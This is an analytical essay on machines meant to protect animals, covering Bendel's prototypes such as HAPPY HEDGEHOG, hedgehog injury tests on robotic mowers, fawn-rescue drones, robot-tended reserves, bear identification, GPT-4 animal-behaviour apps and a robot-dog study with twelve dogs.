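Bendel planned three checks for LADYBIRD, a prototype vacuum cleaner that students worked on. A colour sensor would detect red or yellow, a second system would detect the pattern of spots, and image recognition would identify the whole insect. He wanted all three because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, and the machine should normally clean that up.

The business computing students who built the prototype used only the colour sensor because they had too little time and experience to add the rest. Their robot followed Bendel's decision tree, recognised an abstract version of a ladybird, stopped in front of it and sounded an alarm, which was a woman's scream. Bendel calls the result primitive. It shows that a machine can carry out a moral rule, but not that it can find a real ladybird on a carpet, and the robot presumably could not have passed the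 pizza test. Bendel also admits that ladybirds on floors at home are not a pressing problem.

Bendel believes that robot mowers probably kill thousands of hedgehogs a year worldwide, mostly young ones, though he gives no source for the number. For HAPPY HEDGEHOG, four students gave a prototype mower a thermal camera and a second camera for image recognition. When the thermal camera detected a warm object, the mower paused, pointed the second camera at it and used image recognition, trained on more than 300 pictures of hedgehogs, to identify it. A lamp helped at night. If the object was a hedgehog, the mower stopped working for an extended period. HAPPY HEDGEHOG was the most advanced of these prototypes, but it did not use an annotated decision tree, the method that Bendel had developed for them.

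Bendel reports that HAPPY HEDGEHOG recognised hedgehogs "with ease" in the laboratory. The project description in *Robots that Spare Animals*, on his website, calls the recognition quite accurate. Neither account gives an error rate or describes a test in a garden with live hedgehogs. In practice, Bendel expects problems with tall, dense grass, dirty lenses and hedgehogs facing away.

The two-step design has a weakness. If the mower pauses for a warm object but fails to recognise it as a hedgehog, it will presumably start again with the animal still in front of it. A simpler mower that stayed away from anything warm would avoid this mistake, though it would leave some grass unmown. It would also protect cats and birds without further training. Neither machine would protect frogs and toads well, because they are often about as cool as the lawn.

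### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

Biologists have meanwhile tested commercially available mowers. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models into hedgehogs that had died at rescue centres, using animals of four sizes, each in three positions, in 216 tests. No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even those with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected young hedgehogs weighing less than 200 grams at all, though in 36 tests the mower passed over them without visibly injuring them.

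In the other 180 tests, the blades injured the hedgehog 45 times. The injuries ranged from small puncture wounds to disembowelment and, in one case, partial decapitation. Seven models never injured a hedgehog, while one did so in eight of nine tests. Mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers whose blades fold away when they hit something hard. Skid plates, which shield the blades from below, also seemed to help.

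A second round of tests, reported by Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)*, produced similar results. The researchers tested 19 models, 17 of them at the headquarters of the mower manufacturer Husqvarna. Seven had ultrasonic or radar sensors. A mower turned away before touching the hedgehog only once, and it did not do so when the test was repeated. The researchers suspect that it had detected something larger in the background, such as the camera recording the test.

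This time, no technical feature had a clear effect on the risk of injury. The earlier analysis had treated repeated runs of the same mower as independent, while the later one allowed for differences between models. The case for skid plates and other single features is therefore weaker than it first appeared. The newer models did generally cause less harm. None of the 19 had a camera, so the results cannot show how safe a mower with modern image recognition would be.

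Dead hedgehogs are also imperfect substitutes for live ones, which may run away. A hedgehog can cover 50 metres in a minute, faster than Husqvarna's mowers, which have top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute. But in separate trials with a disarmed mower, many live hedgehogs stayed where they were, most often standing with their snouts tucked in. The tests show that some mowers can kill hedgehogs but not how often this happens, so they neither confirm nor refute Bendel's figure of thousands a year.

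The results suggest that a mower can spare a hedgehog without recognising it. The safer models bumped gently into the body, registered an obstacle and changed direction, as they would have done for a football. They needed no moral rule about hedgehogs and no pictures of them. This method fails with the smallest animals, which do not push back hard enough, and a camera could make a real difference there. Rasmussen and colleagues also recommend running mowers only in daylight and checking the lawn first, which is much cheaper.

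They also want a standard safety test, so that buyers can recognise hedgehog-friendly mowers by a label. This resembles Bendel's idea of labels for moral machines, but their label would describe what the mower does to a hedgehog rather than the rules in its program. Testers would run each model 60 times against each of two sizes of dummy. A single injury would mean failure, and a mower would earn the label only if it never did more than nudge or flip the dummy.

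To test a mower like HAPPY HEDGEHOG, the testers would have to heat the dummy, as the fawn rescuers did with their plush fawn in Windisch. The mower's thermal camera responds to warm objects, so it probably wouldn't detect a cold plastic dummy, just as it wouldn't have detected the thawed hedgehogs.

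## Should machines also watch over, interpret and rescue animals?

A mower that stops for a hedgehog only avoids harm it would cause itself. Bendel thinks machines could also help animals, and in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* he sorted them by how much they intervene. Passive machines are meant to observe animals without interfering with their lives. Active machines respond to an animal, usually by sparing it, as LADYBIRD and HAPPY HEDGEHOG do. Proactive machines help animals, for example by feeding them, treating their injuries or carrying them out of danger.

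The classes also differ in how much the machines must do alone. A person can steer a passive machine by remote control. An active machine has to perform at least one task by itself, and a proactive one would have to work for long periods with little human help.

### From finding a fawn to carrying it away

Fawn rescue shows how the three classes build on one another.

| Step | How people do it now | What Bendel imagines | Class |
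|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fawn | A drone with a thermal camera searches the field | The same | Passive |
| Stop the harvester | The driver stops it | The drone signals an automatic harvester, which stops by itself | Active |
| Move the fawn | A person carries it away | A robot carries it away | Proactive |

The first step is well established. Bendel traces it to 1999 and the Flying Wildlife Rescuer of the German Aerospace Center, whose drone stores a thermal image and its location every second. Rehkitzrettung Schweiz, which demonstrated the method at the ACI 2026 conference, has saved many thousands of fawns, according to *An Animal–Machine Interaction Perspective*. The demonstration was an easy case because the target was a heated toy, which stood out against a cold December meadow and did not move. The group's record in the field is much better evidence, although the website does not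 give the number of fawns the drones miss.

For the second step, Bendel wrote only that a drone could "in principle" give the command to an automatic harvester. Wind farms already use a similar arrangement. The DTBird system detects approaching birds and can stop the turbines, but the rotors take time to slow down, so a bird may die even when the system detects it.

In 2022 Bendel called the third step "technically hardly feasible", mainly because the robots then available lacked the mechanical ability. A robot would have to cross the field, pick up a live animal without injuring it and put it down somewhere safe. He argued that the fawn would not take on a human scent, so it could return to its mother at once, and that farmers would need fewer helpers. But a helper with gloves would presumably leave little scent too, and Bendel himself rated the system "of unclear benefit for the animals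 concerned". The argument for replacing the helper is therefore mostly economic. Bendel acknowledges this, and adds that farmers also want to avoid breakdowns and having to clean the harvester.

In the abstract of his December 2026 paper on four-legged robots, Bendel distinguishes functional models that can physically manipulate things from social robots, and proposes using both to protect animals. A four-legged robot with an arm seems a natural candidate for carrying a fawn, but the abstract reports no trial with a fawn or any other animal.

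Bendel admits that the classes are loose. The same drone changes from passive to active when someone connects it to the harvester, though it treats the fawn no differently. He also counts the filmmaker John Downer's robot animals as passive, even though a turtle tried to mate with one of them. The classification is more useful for showing which machines exist. Bendel found products or prototypes for most of the passive and active machines, but he labelled all four of his proactive examples as visions: a robot that looks after pets at home, the fawn-carrying robot, rescue robots for disasters, and robots that tend nature reserves.

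### Reserves without people

The reserves are the largest of these visions. Bendel observed that most existing reserves are small and open to people and even vehicles. He would expand them greatly and close them to everyone not needed for conservation. Humans would in effect live in a reserve themselves, to protect the environment from them.

Robots inside would observe the animals, bring food and water, care for the injured, give contraceptives to species that spread too far, and protect animals from poachers and vandals. Fixed cameras, microphones and satellites would supply the robots with data. Staff in a control centre could take over a robot or send in a team. Bendel also suggested that social robots could fill gaps in a herd or help raise orphaned young.

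He stressed that most of this was far off. In 2026 his website compared the idea to Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about deer strolling past computers, and *ACI 2026 Proceedings* includes the comment that the vision has "now come within reach", though his published projects give little support for that claim.

The proposal is to keep people out of a reserve and use robots inside it. The benefits Bendel emphasises, such as animals not getting used to humans, come mainly from keeping people out. A closed reserve without robots would have them too, and would cost less. The robots are therefore justified only by work that people would otherwise have to enter the reserve to do.

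Stopping poachers is the most convincing example, because the robot prevents a harm that humans cause and does not have to touch an animal. Feeding and contraception are harder to reconcile with Bendel's aim of letting animals live naturally. He wants to avoid human contact partly because animals may become dependent on people, but animals fed by robots could come to depend on the robots. Contraception also needs justification if mammals have the right to physical integrity that he endorsed in 2021.

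Some robots would have to decide whether to kill an injured animal. Bendel would leave such decisions to people in the control centre if there were not too many cases. That is sensible, but he wants robots because the reserves would be too big for people to look after at a reasonable cost, and reserves that big would have many injured animals.

### Telling one bear from another

In 2021 Bendel turned to a smaller part of this vision and offered students a thesis on recognising the faces of wolves or bears. Ali Yürekkirmaz designed a system for bears in the Alps. According to *ANIFACE*, a post on Bendel's website Robophilosophy, cameras would identify a bear without needing a collar or an implanted chip. The system would then determine whether that bear was considered harmless or dangerous, and alert the authorities or people nearby.

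Bendel and Yürekkirmaz developed the idea into a paper for the 2022 ACI conference, whose abstract appears in Robophilosophy's *Decoding Animal Language with AI*. They favoured a three-stage plan that starts with fixed cameras and then adds camera drones and ground robots. A control centre would assess the images and intervene when necessary. Yürekkirmaz consulted a representative of KORA, a Swiss organisation that monitors large predators, and surveyed members of the public, but he did not build the system. According to the post, the algorithm and a trial in the Alps remain for later work, so the project has no recognition results.

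Other researchers have since shown that the basic idea can work. The biologist Beth Rosenberg and researchers at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, trained a model on about 73,000 images of more than 100 brown bears at the McNeil River in Alaska. Swissinfo's *How Swiss AI recognises wild animals* reports that the model reliably identifies individual bears there and can flag ones it has not seen before. Bears are hard to tell apart because they have no stripes or spots, their fur changes with the seasons, and they can gain over 100 kilograms before hibernating.

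The dataset took eight years to build at a river where hundreds of bears gather every year to catch salmon. Devis Tuia, who leads an environmental research laboratory at EPFL, thinks a model trained in Alaska is unlikely to work well in Switzerland. An Alpine system would probably need its own photographs, which would be harder to collect because bears in the Alps do not gather along a river in this way.

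Recognising a bear also doesn't show whether it is dangerous. At best, it links the bear to its history. Smithsonian magazine's *How Do Researchers Identify Individual Bears in the Wild* mentions identifying bears involved in attacks on humans as one possible use. That could stop rangers from shooting the wrong bear, but it could also help them find and kill the right one. Bendel and Yürekkirmaz wrote that face recognition in animals "seems to be uncontroversial". People might object more once they knew what happened to the bears the system marked as dangerous.

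### Reading a cow's ears

For Bendel's 2024 project, he and Zbinden built three apps, the Cow Whisperer, the Horse Whisperer and the Dog Whisperer, to prevent dangerous encounters between people and animals. The apps used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also analyse images. A hiker photographs an animal, and the app interprets its body language and surroundings and recommends what to do. The apps were supposed to protect both people and animals, because cows with calves, for example, sometimes attack walkers, and people may kill an animal after an attack.

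Bendel and Zbinden wrote detailed instructions instead of retraining the model. They interviewed five Swiss experts on animal behaviour and gave each app 10 to 15 photographs with notes on the ears, eyes, posture and other features. The project took about 400 hours and cost less than 250 dollars, not counting working time.

Zbinden then ran 25 tests with each app, in pastures, on a horse farm and on walks. He compared the app's statements with what he could see in the photo and gave a point for each match. The apps scored 86.38% for cows, 81.25% for horses and 81.21% for dogs.

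These figures are easy to misread, because they give the share of correct statements and not the share of animals that the app read correctly. The cow app made 222 correct statements out of 257, but 15 of its 25 answers contained at least one mistake. It also did better on easy features than on revealing ones:

| Feature | Correct statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 15 of 15 | 100% |
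| Body | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Ears | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Eyes | 14 of 19 | 74% |
| Gaze | 10 of 14 | 71% |

Misreading a horse's ears can reverse the interpretation of a scene. In an earlier test, the Horse Whisperer interpreted a hand on a horse as a soothing touch that the horse might be enjoying. But the person was provoking the horse, which had turned its ears back in annoyance. The app corrected its interpretation only after Zbinden explained this, and a hiker who needs the app couldn't provide that explanation.

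Zbinden helped build the apps and also scored them. He and Bendel reported that the answers became more precise after they added the experts' material, but they did not score the apps without it, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Outside research also suggests that such models can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Investigating the Capabilities of Large Vision Language Models in Dog Emotion Recognition*, Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini often relied on the background when judging a dog's emotions. When the images were cropped to the face, with little scenery, the models' performance fell almost to chance. This was a harder test than the one Zbinden used, and he and Bendel wanted their apps to consider the surroundings. But surroundings can mislead a model, since a sunny meadow looks peaceful even when the cow in it is about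 to defend her calf.

Bendel and Zbinden found all the recommendations appropriate. When in doubt, the apps advised people to stay calm and keep their distance. This is good advice near almost any unfamiliar cow, but a sign at the gate could provide it too. An app is more useful than a sign when it can identify an animal that is safe to approach, but that is also when a mistake could hurt someone. In one test, the Horse Whisperer did advise that people can approach an alert and relaxed horse "with confidence".

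The scores are for GPT-4 in the summer of 2024 and are weak evidence of how newer models would perform. Bendel and Zbinden kept the apps as prototypes, partly because they had not settled who would be liable for an accident.

### Twelve dogs and a robot called Bao

A machine that helps animals directly has to come close to them, and few people know how the animals will react. In his 2025 chapter on social robots and animals, Bendel wrote that some animals respond to robots with interest, some with indifference and some with panic. In the abstract, he calls for more research on relationships between animals and robots but reports no experiment.

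The Robodog Project, which ran from March to August 2025, was a small step in that direction. For *The Robodog Project*, her bachelor's thesis under Bendel's supervision, Rohr (2025) studied how dogs react to a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that Bendel had named Bao. Twelve dogs each met the robot in six one-minute phases, in which it stood, walked and jumped, both with and without a 3D-printed dog-like head. Rohr analysed the dogs' behaviour on video and interviewed eight owners and a biologist who trains dogs.

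Most of the dogs were cautious but not aggressive. They approached the robot more when it moved, especially when it walked away from them. Signs of stress, such as barking, hiding or avoiding the robot's front, also occurred mainly when it moved. The artificial head made little difference overall, although Robophilosophy's *The Robodog Project is Done* adds that the head seemed to interest the dogs when the robot stood still. The published summaries give no counts for these findings.

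The practical lesson for designers is to work on how a robot moves before working on whether it looks like a dog. This fits the experiment by Zhang and Smith, in which a robot's jerky turns may have frightened a dog more than a straight approach did. But twelve dogs are too few to support general rules, and Robophilosophy's *When the Robodog is Barked at* describes the project as limited to small and medium-sized dogs.

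The dogs also looked to their owners for guidance, so calm behaviour with the owner present is weak evidence of how a dog would behave alone with a robot. Bendel envisions a robot that would stroke, brush and play with a pet while its owner was away, perhaps speaking in the owner's voice. He does say that pets would have to get used to the robot beforehand.

The owners in Rohr's study were open to robot dogs for therapy, for assistance and for people who cannot keep a live dog. They worried about safety, unpredictability, liability, data privacy and animal welfare. The suggested regulations resemble those for drones: trained operators, visible identification, limits on speed and access, and compulsory liability insurance.

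### Would animals be better off without the help?

Bendel and his student rejected CLEANINGFISH, a robotic fish for collecting plastic, because it would disturb aquatic life and be too inefficient. Both objections could apply to other helpful machines. A robot with a similar concept, Gillbert, was later built from a student's idea at the University of Surrey. It filters particles of up to about 2 millimetres from the water, but according to Robophilosophy's *From CLEANINGFISH to Gillbert* (2026), it is mainly used for monitoring and experiments, not large-scale cleaning. In Bendel's terms, Gillbert is therefore closer to a passive machine than a proactive one.

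The reserve robots need the same scrutiny, and there would be far more of them. In the 2022 review, Bendel considered the objection that people should prevent the suffering machines cause by limiting the number of machines. He replied that this "is true, but out of scope". That reply is fair for a vacuum cleaner that people will buy anyway, but not for the reserves, because there the machines are what is being proposed and having fewer of them is the main alternative.

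Another objection is that animals and machines should not share space, because machines may distress animals. Bendel grants that some species would suffer but thinks that at least as many are less stressed by machines than by people. He gives no figures. The comparison also supports using a machine only when a person would otherwise do the job, as with moving a fawn. If nobody would have gone near the animal, the robot adds a disturbance.

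Bendel cites Ditmer, Vincent and colleagues (2015), who found that drones caused a physiological response in bears but only a limited change in behaviour. A bear that appears to ignore a drone may still be stressed, and researchers who judge dogs from video could miss stress in the same way.

Bendel takes privacy less seriously as an objection, though he accepts that some animals, such as non-human primates, sometimes want to be undisturbed. He sees no problem if they cannot perceive the machine. This makes sense if privacy for an animal means being left in peace. Hidden cameras are a greater problem for people, who may object to being recorded even if they never notice the camera. KORA already has to discard many wildlife recordings for data protection reasons because walkers appear in them.

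In a flood or fire, people might also ask why a robot was saving animals while humans needed help. Bendel answers that animals need not have priority. He expects people to use their own strength and most of their machines to save one another, so robots for animals would relieve the rescue workers. This avoids the conflict only if there are robots to spare, since a machine strong enough to carry a calf out of a flooded barn could probably help the farmer too.

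The robots would damage the environment even if they never frightened an animal. Bendel acknowledges that they need metals, rare earths and batteries, and that machine learning can use a lot of power. A fair assessment of a robot-tended reserve would have to count the damage from mining and electricity production elsewhere. He recommends saving resources but does not estimate whether animals would benefit overall.

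Antoine Goetschel's keynote point about animal dignity applies even to well-meant technology. According to *An Animal–Machine Interaction Perspective*, Goetschel, who once represented animals' interests in criminal cases for the canton of Zurich, asked researchers to respect animals' intrinsic value and their interest in not being unduly exploited. He also warned that enthusiasm for innovation should not lead to unnecessary or excessive restrictions on animals' welfare and dignity.

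On this view, an intervention must have a good purpose and also be necessary and proportionate. Carrying a fawn out of a harvester's path is easy to justify, since it takes a few minutes and probably saves the animal's life. Giving a healthy deer contraceptives so that other deer have enough to eat is much harder to justify, because the treated deer does not benefit.
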